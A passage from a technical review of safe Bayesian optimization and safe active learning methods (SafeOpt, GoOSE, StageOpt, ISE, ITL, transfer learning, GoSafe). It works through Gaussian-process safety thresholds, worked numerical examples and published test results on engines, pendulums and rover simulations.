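In SafeOpt's film test, the threshold was the mean of all ratings. Sui and colleagues wanted to avoid recommending films that a user strongly dislikes, but the mean is a stricter standard. Ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5, so if the mean lies between 3 and 4, every film rated 3 counts as a violation. The threshold also depends on which films are in the data, so adding many highly rated films would raise the mean and could make a previously safe recommendation unsafe, even if existing ratings stayed the same. For spinal stimulation, the safety function was the muscle response, and Sui and colleagues say only that it must lie above some threshold. This accounts for the patient's pain only indirectly, because patterns that produce a weak response are often painful.

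Castell Blasco and Bouton based their threshold on the number of mobile-phone users with an acceptable signal. They scaled this number separately for each simulated city, from 0 for the worst antenna setting to 1 for the best, and set h = 0.4. The same threshold can therefore mean different levels of service. It stands for 940 such users in a city where the number ranges from 900 to 1,000, but only 700 where it ranges from 500 to 1,000. The scaling also requires the true minimum and maximum, which were available only because the cities were simulated. For a real network, Castell Blasco and Bouton suggest estimating both from historical records.

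### A cut-off on a classifier's output

The threshold in ODCM, Schillinger's method for working through a list of planned measurements, is a cut-off on a classifier's output. It differs from h, which the test bench has already applied when it labels a point safe or unsafe. The cut-off sets how strongly the labels must favor safety before the method measures a new point, so it acts as the confidence level. If the output were a true probability of safety, Schillinger's cut-off of 0.4 would accept a 60 percent risk of a violation.

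ODCM measures in case of doubt because a cut-off above 0.5 would rule out every point on the list before the first measurement.

In Schillinger's one-input example, lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 moved the upper end of the accepted range from 0.49 to 0.66. He concludes that the choice matters but is not extremely critical. The lower cut-off looks riskier than that, because it would presumably accept an input already measured as unsafe. The five measurements were equally spaced from 0 to 0.8, and 0.49 is almost midway between those at 0.4 and 0.6, which suggests that the one at 0.6 was unsafe.

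ODCM also requires a straight path of accepted inputs from a known safe point to each new one. In the one-input example, this rules out everything to the right of the first rejected input, even where the classifier's output rises again. With two inputs, ODCM cannot go around an unsafe area as SafeOpt can, so it may miss safe points behind it.

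## How far a model can vouch for inputs it has not tried

A learner using the confidence rule can move outward without a Lipschitz constant, but only in small steps. With common kernels, the correlation between two inputs falls with distance, so the GP's predictions revert to the prior a short way from the inputs already tried.

### The correlation needed to certify an input

Take a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and β = 2, and suppose the learner knows that g is exactly 1 at one input. At a neighbor whose correlation with that input is ρ, the GP's mean is ρ and its standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²). The learner can certify the neighbor if

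ρ − 2√(1 − ρ²) ≥ h.

The table gives the smallest correlation that satisfies this, and the distance in length-scales at which two common kernels fall to that correlation.

| Threshold h | Correlation needed | Distance, squared exponential kernel | Distance, Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The correlation has to be high because even a value of 0.95 leaves a standard deviation of 0.31.

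Better data near the starting point extends the range less than one might expect. With the squared exponential kernel and h = 0, a known value of 3 instead of 1 extends it from 0.47 to 1.09 length-scales, and a value of 10 extends it to 1.8. Adding a second exact value of 1, half a length-scale behind the first, extends it only from 0.47 to 0.60.

The learner can measure at the edge of this range and continue from there, but its steps shrink as g approaches the threshold. Judging only from an input where g is 0.2, it can certify inputs up to 0.1 length-scales away. To reach a second safe region, it would have to certify an input on the far side of an unsafe gap using readings from the near side, where g is already close to h.

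### A limit on all such learners

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. They assume independent normal noise with variance s² and a GP with a prior mean of zero and a prior variance of at most 1. They also assume that the kernel weakens with distance, so that for any small positive covariance κ there is a distance r beyond which the kernel value never exceeds κ. Squared exponential and Matérn kernels meet this condition, but a cosine kernel does not because its correlation keeps returning to 1. The squares of the N readings must also add up to at most N, as they do when the user normalizes the readings to mean zero and unit variance.

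With a prior variance of 1 and any κ below s/√N, every input at least r away from all measured inputs then satisfies

P(g(x) ≥ h) ≤ Φ( (Nκ/s² − h) / √(1 − Nκ²/s²) ).

If the right side is below Φ(β), the learner cannot certify anything beyond the distance r.

The proof starts from the formula for the GP's mean, which multiplies the vector of kernel values by the inverse of K + s²I and then by the readings. Each of the N kernel values is at most κ, so their vector has a length of at most κ√N. The readings have a length of at most √N. Noise adds s² to every eigenvalue of K, so the inverse matrix can stretch a vector by no more than 1/s². The product of these three limits is Nκ/s², which is the highest the mean can be. The same reasoning shows that the data can reduce the variance by at most Nκ²/s². Putting both into the probability rule gives the bound. (The formula can be slightly too strict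 when h exceeds Nκ/s², but the probability of safety is then below 50 percent anyway.)

The proof does not depend on how the learner chooses its measurements, so the limit applies to both safe active learning and safe Bayesian optimization.

In the paper's example, the safety function is sin(10x³ − 5x − 10) + x²/3 − 1/2, which has two safe regions more than 0.7 apart. The learner has ten readings from one region, with a noise variance of 0.01, and uses h = 0 and β = 2. For κ = 0.002, the numerator of the bound is 10 × 0.002/0.01 = 2 and the denominator is 0.998, so the bound is almost exactly Φ(2), the level the learner requires. A Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 falls to 0.002 at 4.485 length-scales. The fitted length-scale is 0.1256, so the radius r is about 0.56, and the second region, more than 0.7 away, lies outside it.

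Li and colleagues conclude that a conventional learner will never explore the second region, but the calculation shows this only for ten readings, because the radius r grows as the learner collects more. With 80 readings, κ has to be 0.00025 and r rises to 0.70.

The conclusion still holds in practice because the bound is very loose. Under the same kernel, a single exact value of 1 certifies inputs up to 0.38 length-scales away, about a twelfth of the theorem's radius. The proof allows for ten readings that all push the estimate in the same direction and bring it to 2, although the readings are typically around 1 in size. When the learner in the example took more measurements in the first region, its estimated safe set hardly changed.

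### When the prior already counts every input as safe

Li and colleagues prove in a corollary that such a radius exists for every threshold h of zero or more, and for negative thresholds that meet the earlier condition β > |h|/σ₀, where σ₀ is the prior standard deviation. As κ shrinks to zero, the fraction inside Φ approaches −h/σ₀. If that limit is smaller than β, some distance is far enough to stop the learner.

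When a threshold only just meets this condition, the learner can treat inputs far from its data as safe. With one exact measurement of 1 and h = −1.9, an input needs a correlation of only 0.09 with the measured one, which the squared exponential kernel gives at a distance of 2.2 length-scales. At h = −2, the input needs no correlation.

Even when the threshold easily meets the condition, the prior can be lenient about untried inputs. In one engine test by Li and colleagues, the normalized temperature could not exceed 1. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the GP gives any untried input an 84 percent chance of being safe, although only about 53 percent of the input space was safe. The conventional learner eventually covered the whole safe area in this test, perhaps partly because the threshold was lenient.

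### Linear and monotone safety functions

The most direct way to reach a second safe region is to have an expert name a safe input there. If nobody can, the learner needs some other information about g.

One possibility is to make a stronger assumption about the shape of g. Losalka and Scarlett (2023), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, explain how much this matters. Suppose g is constant throughout a large seed set. A Matérn kernel still allows g to have bumps outside the seed set that are exactly zero inside it, and the learner cannot tell from any amount of seed set data which bumps go up and which go down. If g is linear or polynomial, readings from a small seed set can be enough to learn it everywhere. The squared exponential kernel falls in between, since it rules out bumps that are exactly zero outside a limited area.

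For example, suppose g is a straight line, the seed inputs are −0.1 and 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. After nine readings at each seed input, the standard deviation of the fitted line at x = 1 is 0.24. With β = 2, the learner can certify x = 1 if the fitted value there is 0.5, even though x = 1 is ten times as far from the center as the seed inputs.

*Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) develops this approach for several linear limits with unknown coefficients. The algorithm measures on both sides of the current input along each axis and estimates the coefficients by least squares. It then accepts only inputs that are safe for every set of coefficients in a confidence region around the estimate. This amounts to the confidence rule, with the standard deviation of a linear regression in place of the GP's. With probability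 at least 1 − δ, every input the algorithm moves to is safe. The points it measures around these inputs can still fall slightly outside the limits unless the user tightens the limits, which requires a bound on their slope.

The multiplier is again very large in general. With two inputs, one limit, 100 readings and a failure probability of 0.5 percent in the current round, it is about 131. If the noise is normal and the user fixes the measurement points in advance, it drops to about 3.6.

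A learner that assumes g is linear has no protection if g curves. Suppose g is actually 1 − x², which is safe up to x = 1, and all readings are taken near x = 0.2. A line fitted there reaches zero only at x = 2.6. The regression's standard deviation grows with distance from the readings, but more readings near 0.2 would reduce it, and the learner would then classify inputs beyond 1 as safe with high confidence.

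Losalka and Scarlett make a weaker assumption, that increasing one particular input can only make the system less safe and that setting it to zero is safe whatever the other inputs are. For each combination of the other inputs, the learner finds the highest setting it can certify as safe. It then measures at the most uncertain of these boundary points. Unsafe areas cannot keep the learner from reaching other safe areas, because it can always reduce the first input to zero, change the others and then increase the first again. The fuel system might meet this assumption if the rail pressure rises with pump actuation at every speed and stays low when the pump is idle.

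With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner knows the boundary after T measurements to within

ε = 2β√(8γ/T),

where γ is the maximum information gain. This is a slow guarantee: with β = 5 and γ = 5, an accuracy of 0.1 requires 400,000 measurements. Losalka and Scarlett tried the method on a simulated pendulum that hangs at various starting angles and must not swing past the upright position. The risky input was the initial push, and without a push the pendulum could never get that far. Each run took only 100 measurements, but they were free of noise, so the test says little about noisy systems.

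### Dips that come close to the threshold

*Safe global optimization of expensive noisy black-box functions in the δ-Lipschitz framework* (Sergeyev, Candelieri and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that can cross a dip where g comes close to the threshold but stays safe. It does not cross small gaps where g briefly falls below the threshold, although Li and colleagues list the earlier method as a way to do so. The paper states that the method will never find a separate safe region that has no seed input.

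It assumes a known Lipschitz constant L and noise that never exceeds a known size b. A reading z at one input then certifies every input within a distance d for which

z − 2b − L·d ≥ h.

One b allows for the reading being higher than the true value, and the other for the next reading being lower than its true value. Sergeyev and colleagues apply the safety rule to the readings themselves. Under these assumptions, the guarantee holds with certainty.

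Because the noise has a hard limit, the learner can repeat a measurement and keep the highest result. Suppose g is 0.3, b is 0.1, L is 1 and h is 0. A reading of 0.25 certifies a distance of only 0.05, but a reading of 0.39 certifies 0.19, and the best possible reading of 0.4 certifies 0.2. The learner stops after a preset number of attempts, or earlier if its highest and lowest readings are almost 2b apart, because the highest must then be close to the maximum.

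The learner can therefore cross dips, but doing so takes many measurements. In 18 test problems with one input each, it took between 41 and 1,002 measurements to map the safe area it could reach. The guarantee would fail if the sensor's noise had no strict limit, because the learner deliberately keeps the highest readings, and a single freak reading could make it classify an unsafe input as safe.

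### Stopping an experiment in time

*GoSafe* can cross unsafe gaps because a bad controller for a robot or other moving system takes some time to do harm, so a computer can intervene in time. The algorithm first explores controller settings from the robot's normal starting state, as SafeOpt does. It then varies the starting state too, to learn which controllers can safely take over from which states. Finally, it tries settings that the GP cannot certify as safe, and switches to a backup controller if the robot reaches the edge of the states from which a backup is known to work.

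With probability at least 1 − δ, the system stays within its limits at every moment of every run. The learner can find the best controller overall only if that controller keeps the system in states with a known rescue. Otherwise the computer interrupts it every time, and the learner cannot measure its performance. The safety theorem also assumes continuous monitoring. Real sensors take readings at intervals, so the computer has to switch to the rescue some distance before the edge of these states, and that distance depends on how fast the system moves.

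The test used a Furuta pendulum, a pole balanced on the end of a rotating arm, with two controller settings to tune. The learner began its global search after 20 runs in the first stage and 100 in the second. The computer interrupted most of the global search runs, but the search eventually found a second safe region, where the best controller was slightly better than the best one in the first region. The pole never fell. A constrained optimization method without safety guarantees found a similar controller after 28 runs with 10 failures in one trial, and after 18 runs with 7 failures in another.

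This is good evidence that the backup mechanism works, although the experiment did not follow the theorem closely. It used a constant width multiplier of 1.73, and the learner recorded a safety value of zero for each interrupted run. More than 100 additional runs also produced only a small gain in performance. The approach cannot help when harm is immediate, as with a painful pattern of spinal stimulation.

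### Data from a similar system

Engineers often already have measurements from a similar system, such as an earlier engine or a simulation. Li and colleagues call this system the source and the new one the target. Their preferred model treats the target's safety function as the source's plus a difference, with a separate GP for each part.

Suppose there are enough source data to determine the source's value at some input almost exactly. The estimate for the target is then the same value, and its standard deviation is that of the difference, σ_d. The learner can certify the input if

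(source value) − βσ_d ≥ h,

however far it is from any target reading. With σ_d = 0.3, β = 2 and h = 0, this holds wherever the source value is at least 0.6, including in a separate safe region.

Li and colleagues compared this model with a conventional safe learner, and the table gives averages. Each test had 100 to 500 source readings and 10 or 20 initial target readings, followed by 50 to 200 new measurements. Branin and Hartmann are standard test functions, and the engine data came from two related engines.

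| Test | Safe regions explored, conventional | Safe regions explored, transfer | Safe measurements, conventional | Safe measurements, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random functions, 1 input | 1.0 | 1.8 | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| Random functions, 2 inputs | 1.3 | 2.8 | 95.8% | 97.4% |
| Branin, 2 inputs | 1 | 2 | 100% | 99.9% |
| Hartmann, 3 inputs | not counted | not counted | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| Engine, 13 inputs | not counted | not counted | 95.4% | 93.6% |

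The transfer learner reached regions that the conventional one missed, with a similar safety record. But for the first three tests, Li and colleagues kept only functions with at least two separate safe regions, each partly safe in the source too, so the source data was always a good guide to where the safe regions were. The results show that the method can use a good source, but they don't show how often real sources are good enough.

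Transfer helped even where the safe area had no apparent separate regions. On the Hartmann function and on data from another engine, both learners eventually covered the safe area, but the transfer learner needed fewer measurements.

The 13-input engine is the hardest test. Both learners accepted inputs at a 97.7 percent safety level, which allows about 5 unsafe measurements in 200. The conventional learner made about 9 and the transfer learner about 13. A transfer learner with a more flexible model of the relationship between the two engines made about 18. Li and colleagues suspect this model had too many parameters for so little data and was overconfident at first. A competing method, which learned its GP settings from the source data and then kept them fixed, made 47.

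Source data also slow the calculations, because the time to fit a GP grows with the cube of the number of readings. Li and colleagues therefore process the source data once and reuse the result. On the 13-input engine, this cut the time for the last model fit from 503 seconds to 19, compared with 10 seconds for the conventional learner. However, the settings for the source have to be correct from the start, since later readings cannot change them.

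### When the source misleads

Transfer is risky because the learner can estimate σ_d only where it has target readings, and at first these are all near the seed. Suppose the two engines agree closely there, so that the fitted σ_d is 0.2, and the source has a value of 1 in a distant region. The learner computes a lower bound of 0.6 for that region and measures there. If the new engine's true value in that region is −0.5, the first measurement there is a violation. The reading corrects the model, but too late if a single violation can destroy the engine.

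A source that is wrong everywhere is less dangerous. If the two safety functions are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, their difference has a variance of 2. Once the learner has inferred this from the target readings, σ_d rises to 1.4, and the learner relies on the source only where the source function is at least 2.8. Li and colleagues note that with an unrelated source, a transfer learner may perform like a conventional one if its kernel includes the conventional kernel as a special case. The difference model does not meet this condition, because it always adds the source function in full.

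Castell Blasco and Bouton deliberately tested poor sources in simulations of mobile-phone antennas. They gave each learner data from the least similar antenna, with an average correlation of 0.39 for one antenna setting and 0.15 for the other. The learners found good settings about as quickly as they did without transferred data. But the comparison did not include violations, so it does not show whether a poor source makes the learner less safe.

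Their model gives transferred readings less weight when the correlation is low, and they suggest rejecting sources below a minimum correlation in future. That would screen out antennas that differ everywhere, but it would not reliably catch a local difference, because two systems can be highly correlated over the whole range and still differ in the region the learner is about to enter.

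## Choosing the next safe measurement

The estimated safe set determines where the learner may measure. To choose among these inputs, the learner needs a second rule, called an acquisition function, which scores each one by how useful a measurement there would be. The learner measures at the input with the highest score.

An ordinary optimization rule can perform poorly when it is applied only inside the safe set. Bottero and colleagues showed this in a 2024 paper using max-value entropy search (MES), which measures where a reading would reveal the most about the highest value of the task output. They drew 50 two-input test problems from a GP. When one function served as both task output and safety function, MES restricted to the safe set did about as well as SafeOpt, because the edge of the set often looks like a promising place for the maximum and searching there also extends the set. When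 they drew the two functions independently, it did very poorly, since the learner usually has no reason to visit the edge.

The rules below give the learner such a reason in different ways. Suppose three safe inputs P, Q and R lie on a line, and U is the nearest input that the learner has not yet certified as safe. As in SafeOpt, the task output is also the safety function. The threshold h is 0 and the Lipschitz constant L is 1 per length-scale.

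| Input | Confidence interval for g | Width | Distance to U, in length-scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.4 to 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Q | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| R | 0.3 to 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

### The most uncertain safe input

Schreiter and colleagues choose the safe input where the task model's prediction has the largest entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a GP, the entropy of the next task reading is

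H(x) = ½ ln(2πe(σ_f²(x) + s²)),

where σ_f is the standard deviation of the task model and s² is the noise variance of the task readings. If the noise is the same everywhere, the rule simply picks the largest σ_f. In the example that is R, which has the widest interval. A reading at R will not help to certify U, and R cannot be the maximum because its upper bound of 1.3 is below P's lower bound of 1.4. For a learner that wants an accurate model of the whole safe region, R is still a sensible choice.

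The rule tends to place too many measurements at the edge of the safe region. Suppose the region is a square two length-scales wide, and the learner has taken one reading at its center with a noise variance of 0.01. The standard deviation is then 0.80 at the middle of each side and 0.93 at the corners, so the learner measures at the corners first. The problem gets worse with more inputs. On a grid with ten values per input, 36 percent of the points lie on the border with two inputs and 79 percent with seven.

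Li, Toussaint and colleagues (2025) describe this overemphasis on the border as a known problem with entropy in *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition*. When they trained neural networks to choose measurements without a safety limit, some networks measured only at the border, much more often with the plain entropy objective. To counter this, they subtracted from this objective the entropy that the chosen readings would still have if the learner also knew the readings at many random inputs. An isolated reading at the border then scores lower because it gives little information about the rest of the space.

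The estimated safe set grows through measurements at its edge, so a learner using the entropy rule can explore without being explicitly instructed to. These measurements also carry the highest risk that the safety rule allows. The entropy rule uses only the task model, so if the safety function is a different quantity, the learner may ignore an edge where the task output is already clear, even though measuring there would add new inputs to the safe set.

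### Expanders and maximizers

SafeOpt restricts the choice to inputs that could help in one of two ways. Write u(x) for the upper confidence bound, the counterpart of ℓ(x). A safe input is a maximizer if it might have the highest value in the safe set:

u(x) ≥ max ℓ(x′) over all safe x′.

A safe input is an expander if it could certify at least one input x′ outside the safe set, should its true value turn out to be as high as its interval permits:

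u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The learner then measures at the maximizer or expander with the widest interval. In the example, the highest lower bound is 1.4, so only P is a maximizer. Q is an expander, because 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 is above the threshold. R is neither, since 1.3 − 1.5 = −0.2 is not above the threshold. SafeOpt therefore measures at Q, although R has the widest interval.

The safety test uses the pessimistic lower bound, while the expander test uses the optimistic upper bound. Q's lower bound of 0.1 is too low to certify U, which is 0.2 away, but its upper bound is high enough that further readings might. While the safe set stays the same, the intervals can only shrink, and Sui and colleagues explain that the two groups of candidates shrink with them. When the learner certifies a new input, both groups may grow again.

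The choice of L affects this rule even if the safety test does not use it. In 2022, Bottero and colleagues tried several values on the function e^(−x) + 0.05, starting at x = 0. The function stays above the safety threshold of zero everywhere, but it rises steeply to the left and falls toward 0.05 to the right. When L was too low, nearly every input counted as an expander, so the learner took measurements on the left that were unlikely to extend the safe set. Setting L too high could leave the learner with no expanders as soon as its estimates on the right came close to the threshold.

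Berkenkamp and colleagues removed L from the expander test as well. For each candidate x, their version updates the GP with an imaginary reading at the upper bound and checks whether the safe set would grow. Updating the GP for every candidate takes a lot of computation on a large grid.

Both versions also need a grid. With 100 values per input, the grid has a million points for three inputs and ten billion for five. Bottero and colleagues put the practical limit for such methods at about three inputs.

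### Expanding first and optimizing later

StageOpt, which Yanan Sui, Vincent Zhuang and colleagues introduced in 2018, has two phases. In the first, the learner measures only at expanders, again choosing the one with the widest interval. In the second, it keeps the safe set it has found and searches for the maximum within it.

Suppose a few more readings narrow Q's interval to between 0.1 and 0.7. U is still uncertified and Q is still an expander. SafeOpt now measures at P, because P's interval is wider. StageOpt measures at Q again, because P is not an expander and can't be measured until the second phase.

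Because the two phases are separate, the user can choose any optimization rule for the second and can replace the first with an active learning method designed only to learn about safety. The separation also suits a user who wants a map of the safe region anyway.

If the user wants only the best setting, StageOpt can waste much of the first phase. Turchetta and colleagues illustrate this with a function whose maximum is already known to be safe. StageOpt still takes many measurements close to the threshold, because inputs there could extend the safe set. SafeOpt has a milder form of the same weakness, since it also measures at expanders that are irrelevant to finding the maximum.

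### Checking safety only where the task needs it

Turchetta and colleagues designed GoOSE (Goal-Oriented Safe Exploration) to avoid this waste. It is added to an ordinary algorithm that doesn't account for safety, which they call the oracle. The oracle proposes the input it ranks highest. If that input is in the estimated safe set, the learner measures there. If not, GoOSE takes safe measurements elsewhere until it can either certify the proposed input as safe or rule it out.

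To rule inputs out, GoOSE keeps a second, optimistic set. This set contains every input x′ that the learner might still be able to certify, meaning that some x already in the set satisfies

u(x) − L·d(x, x′) − ε ≥ h,

where ε is the accuracy to which the learner can estimate g. GoOSE starts from the safe set and applies the condition repeatedly, and the oracle may propose only inputs from the result.

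If the oracle proposes P in the example, GoOSE measures there at once and may never return to Q. If it proposes U, GoOSE looks for safe inputs that could certify U, and only Q qualifies. With ε = 0.1, the learner measures at Q until Q's interval is at most 0.1 wide. If Q's lower bound has then reached 0.2, U is safe. Otherwise, Q's upper bound is below 0.3, so U drops out of the optimistic set and the oracle makes a new proposal.

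When the proposal is many steps away, GoOSE needs intermediate targets just outside the safe set. A priority function ranks them, for example by the estimated length of the path from each target to the proposal. The learner picks the highest-priority target that it can still learn about, and measures at the most uncertain safe input that could certify that target as safe.

The guarantee holds for any priority function. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner measures only safe inputs and needs no more safety measurements than the proven limit for exploring the whole reachable safe set. It comes near this limit only if the oracle repeatedly proposes inputs at the edge of the safe set. After that, the oracle chooses inputs as it would if the safe set had been given from the start.

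Turchetta and colleagues tested GoOSE on optimization by combining it with GP-UCB, the algorithm of Srinivas and colleagues, which measures wherever the upper confidence bound is highest. They used 40 random functions with one input and 10 with two inputs. The task output was also the safety function, and the noise standard deviation was 0.01. GoOSE approached the best reachable value faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt, and its lead was larger with two inputs, where the safe set has a longer edge. The comparison counted all measurements, including those that GoOSE took only to check safety.

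GoOSE was also tested on finding safe paths across a map, where the learner moves from square to square and a step is safe if its safety value is high enough. On 800 random maps, an earlier algorithm that explores without a destination needed about 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE to find a first path. In a simulation of a Mars rover, based on real terrain from 16 sites, the steepest slope allowed was 25 degrees. The table gives averages over 64 pairs of start and destination, as a percentage of the result for the algorithm without a destination. SEO is a competing method that is not guaranteed to find a path even if one exists.

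| | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements until the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the route driven while exploring | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per step | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE used the fewest measurements but drove the rover much further than SEO did, because its priority function did not account for the rover's current position. Before each run, Turchetta and colleagues also fitted the kernel's parameters to 1,000 noisy readings from random places on the map, which they suggest could come from satellite images. This gave the learner an advantage it would not usually have in an engine test.

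GoOSE saves more measurements when the task can ignore more of the safe region. It can save many when the task is to find one good setting or one path. But in safe active learning, the task model has to be accurate everywhere, so the oracle would eventually select inputs all along the region's edge.

### Information about whether an input is safe

All these rules choose measurements where an interval is wide. Bottero and colleagues object that this only indirectly serves the learner's goal of finding out whether inputs outside the safe set are safe. Their method, information-theoretic safe exploration (ISE), calculates how much a safe measurement would reveal about the safety of those inputs.

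For every input z, they define an indicator Ψ(z), which is 1 if g(z) is at least h and 0 otherwise. If p is the GP's probability that z is unsafe, the entropy of the indicator is

H[Ψ(z)] = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This is highest, at 0.69, when p is 50 percent. It is 0.11 when p is 2.3 percent, the highest risk that the confidence rule accepts with β = 2, and it approaches zero as the learner becomes certain either way. The value of measuring at a safe input x is the expected drop in this entropy,

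I(x, z) = H[Ψ(z)] − E[H[Ψ(z)] after a reading at x],

where E is the average over all readings that the GP considers possible. This quantity is called the mutual information between the reading and the indicator. In each round, the learner searches for the pair of inputs with the highest I(x, z), where x must be in the safe set and z can be anywhere, and then measures at x.

The average has no closed formula, so Bottero and colleagues replace the entropy with a bell curve that has the same height and curvature at its peak. With h = 0 and R = μ(z)/σ(z), it is

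H[Ψ(z)] ≈ ln 2 · exp(−c₁R²), where c₁ = 1/(π ln 2) ≈ 0.46.

The approximation is very close. If z has an estimate of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, R is 0.5 and both formulas give 0.618. The average can now be worked out exactly, and the result is

I(x, z) ≈ ln 2 · [exp(−c₁R²) − √((1 − r)/(1 + c₂r)) · exp(−c₁R²/(1 + c₂r))],

with c₂ = 2c₁ − 1 ≈ −0.08 and

r = ρ² σ²(x)/(σ²(x) + s²(x)).

Here ρ is the correlation between g(x) and g(z) under the current GP, and s²(x) is the noise variance of a reading at x. The number r is the squared correlation between the noisy reading at x and the true value at z. A measurement is therefore most useful when the safety of z is in doubt, g(x) and g(z) are strongly correlated, and the noise at x is small compared with the uncertainty about g(x).

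This rule doesn't need L, a grid, or a separate list of expanders. At first the learner mostly measures near the edge of the safe set. Once more readings there would add little information, it moves to the interior, because z may also lie inside the set. The search is hard because it covers x and z at the same time. With five inputs, it has to optimize ten numbers, and the score can have many local peaks. For problems with more inputs, Bottero and colleagues restrict each search to a randomly chosen line.

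### When some measurements are noisier than others

ISE has an advantage when noise varies across inputs because the noise variance appears in r. Suppose the learner can choose between a safe input in a low-noise region and one in a noisy region. Each has a correlation of 0.8 with a nearby uncertified input, and both uncertified inputs have R = 0.5.

| | Quiet region | Noisy region |
|---|---|---|
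| Standard deviation of g before the reading | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| r | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Mutual information | 0.18 | 0.04 |

ISE starts in the quiet region, whereas a learner that picks the widest interval starts in the noisy region, where a reading gives less than a quarter as much information. That learner would take three readings there before the standard deviation fell below 0.4 and it moved to the quiet region.

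Bottero and colleagues tested this on a function with two equally high peaks on opposite sides of the seed input and more noise on one side. In 2022, they used nine and ten inputs and averaged over 70 runs. ISE certified inputs further from the seed than the StageOpt-style methods did, so it found better safe settings with the same number of measurements. In 2024, they repeated the test with four and six inputs and 30 runs, and ISE also did better than SafeOpt. They explain that SafeOpt measured about equally often on both sides and so stayed closer to the seed.

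The tests do not show how much of this gain comes from looking at the safety of outside inputs. Bottero and colleagues did not test a much simpler change, which is to keep SafeOpt's expanders and choose among them by ½ ln(1 + σ²(x)/s²(x)), the information that a reading at x gives about g(x). In the example, this score is 0.80 for the quiet region and 0.11 for the noisy one, so it leads to the better choice too. ISE also requires the noise level at every input, which an engineer would have to estimate for a real machine.

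### How ISE compares when the noise is constant

ISE's advantage is smaller when the noise is the same everywhere. In 2022, Bottero and colleagues drew 100 functions with two inputs from a GP and allowed 100 measurements for each. ISE certified at least as much of the input space as StageOpt did with any Lipschitz constant they tried, and about as much as the version by Berkenkamp and colleagues that does not use one. All methods used β = 2, and on average between one and five in 10,000 measurements were unsafe. When they tuned a simulated controller with three settings, ISE and StageOpt needed about the same number of measurements.

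For optimization, the 2024 paper combines ISE with MES. In each round, the learner calculates how much information a measurement at each safe input would give about the safety of another input, and how much it would give about the best value in the safe set. It then measures the input where the larger of these two amounts is highest. The learner can compare them directly because both are amounts of information, although Bottero and colleagues say that this works best when the task output and the safety function have a similar scale.

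The combined method performed about as well as SafeOpt on the 50 random problems from the start of this section and on a simulated pendulum. The paper labels its violation rates as percentages, but they only make sense as fractions of all measurements. Read that way, about 0.1 percent of measurements were unsafe for both the combined method and SafeOpt, compared with 0.4 percent for MES inside the safe set and 38 percent for MES without restriction.

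ISE did better than some versions of SafeOpt on a function with one input and a long stretch where g comes very close to the threshold. The learner had to measure g very accurately along this stretch to reach the best setting beyond it. SafeOpt crossed the stretch quickly with a suitable L, but took longer if L was too low or too high. These results support using ISE mainly when the user cannot choose a good L, when there are too many inputs for a grid, or when the noise varies.

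The proofs give little indication of how many measurements ISE needs. The 2022 paper shows that if the safe set stops growing, the uncertainty inside it eventually falls below any chosen level. The 2024 paper shows that, with a finite number of inputs, the learner also certifies the whole reachable safe set with probability at least 1 − δ. But the bound in the 2022 paper grows extremely fast. If estimates in the safe set go up to 1, the noise variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation has to fall to 0.1, the bound exceeds 10²² measurements. An input with an estimate of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 is almost certainly safe, so ISE gains practically nothing by measuring there again. The proof still requires the uncertainty to fall at such inputs. In practice, a learner can extend the safe set without estimating its interior that accurately.

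### Aiming at targets outside the safe set

In 2024, Jonas Hübotter and colleagues published ITL, a method that separates the inputs where the learner may measure from those it is meant to learn about. The user specifies a set of permitted inputs and a set of targets, A. The sets may overlap, one may contain the other, or they may have nothing in common. The learner chooses the permitted measurement that gives the most information about the function's values at the targets. This is called transductive active learning because the goal is to learn about particular inputs instead of the function everywhere. Bottero and colleagues describe ITL as parallel and independent work on a more general problem.

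For a GP, the information from a reading at x is

½ ln[(σ²(x) + s²)/(σ²(x | A) + s²)],

where σ²(x | A) is the variance that would remain at x if the learner already knew the values at all the targets. If this variance is much smaller than σ²(x), the targets and x have a lot in common, and a reading at x is useful. With a single target, the formula simplifies to −½ ln(1 − r), where r is the same number as in ISE. In the noise example, it gives 0.36 for the quiet region and 0.07 for the noisy one, so this rule also chooses the quiet region.

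The method becomes a form of safe Bayesian optimization when the permitted inputs are the estimated safe set and the targets are all inputs that could still be the maximum. Some of those targets lie outside the safe set, which makes it useful to measure near the set's edge, but only where the maximum might lie beyond it. GoOSE has a similar aim but uses a separate search for intermediate targets, whereas this method uses a single formula.

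ISE scores a measurement by how much it reduces uncertainty about whether a target is safe, while the transductive rule scores it by how much it reduces uncertainty about the target's exact value. Suppose the estimate at a target is five standard deviations above the threshold. ISE gives practically no credit for a measurement related to that target, because there is almost no doubt that the target is safe. The transductive rule gives as much credit as it would if the estimate were near the threshold, because the exact value is still uncertain. That is useful if the target might be the best setting, but wasteful if the only goal is to extend the safe set.

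The result depends on choosing good targets. Information fades quickly with distance. With the squared exponential kernel, even a noiseless measurement provides only about 0.00006 units of information about a target three length-scales away. If all the targets are that far away, the learner must choose between measurements that all score close to zero. Adding targets just outside the safe set would guide it better.

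### A neural network that proposes the next measurement

All the rules so far require fitting or updating a GP after every measurement and then searching for the best input. Li and colleagues avoid this work during the experiment by training a small neural network beforehand. The network has about 300,000 parameters, takes all the data so far and the number of measurements left, and returns the next input. They call the method amortized safe active learning because the computation used for training is spread over many later experiments.

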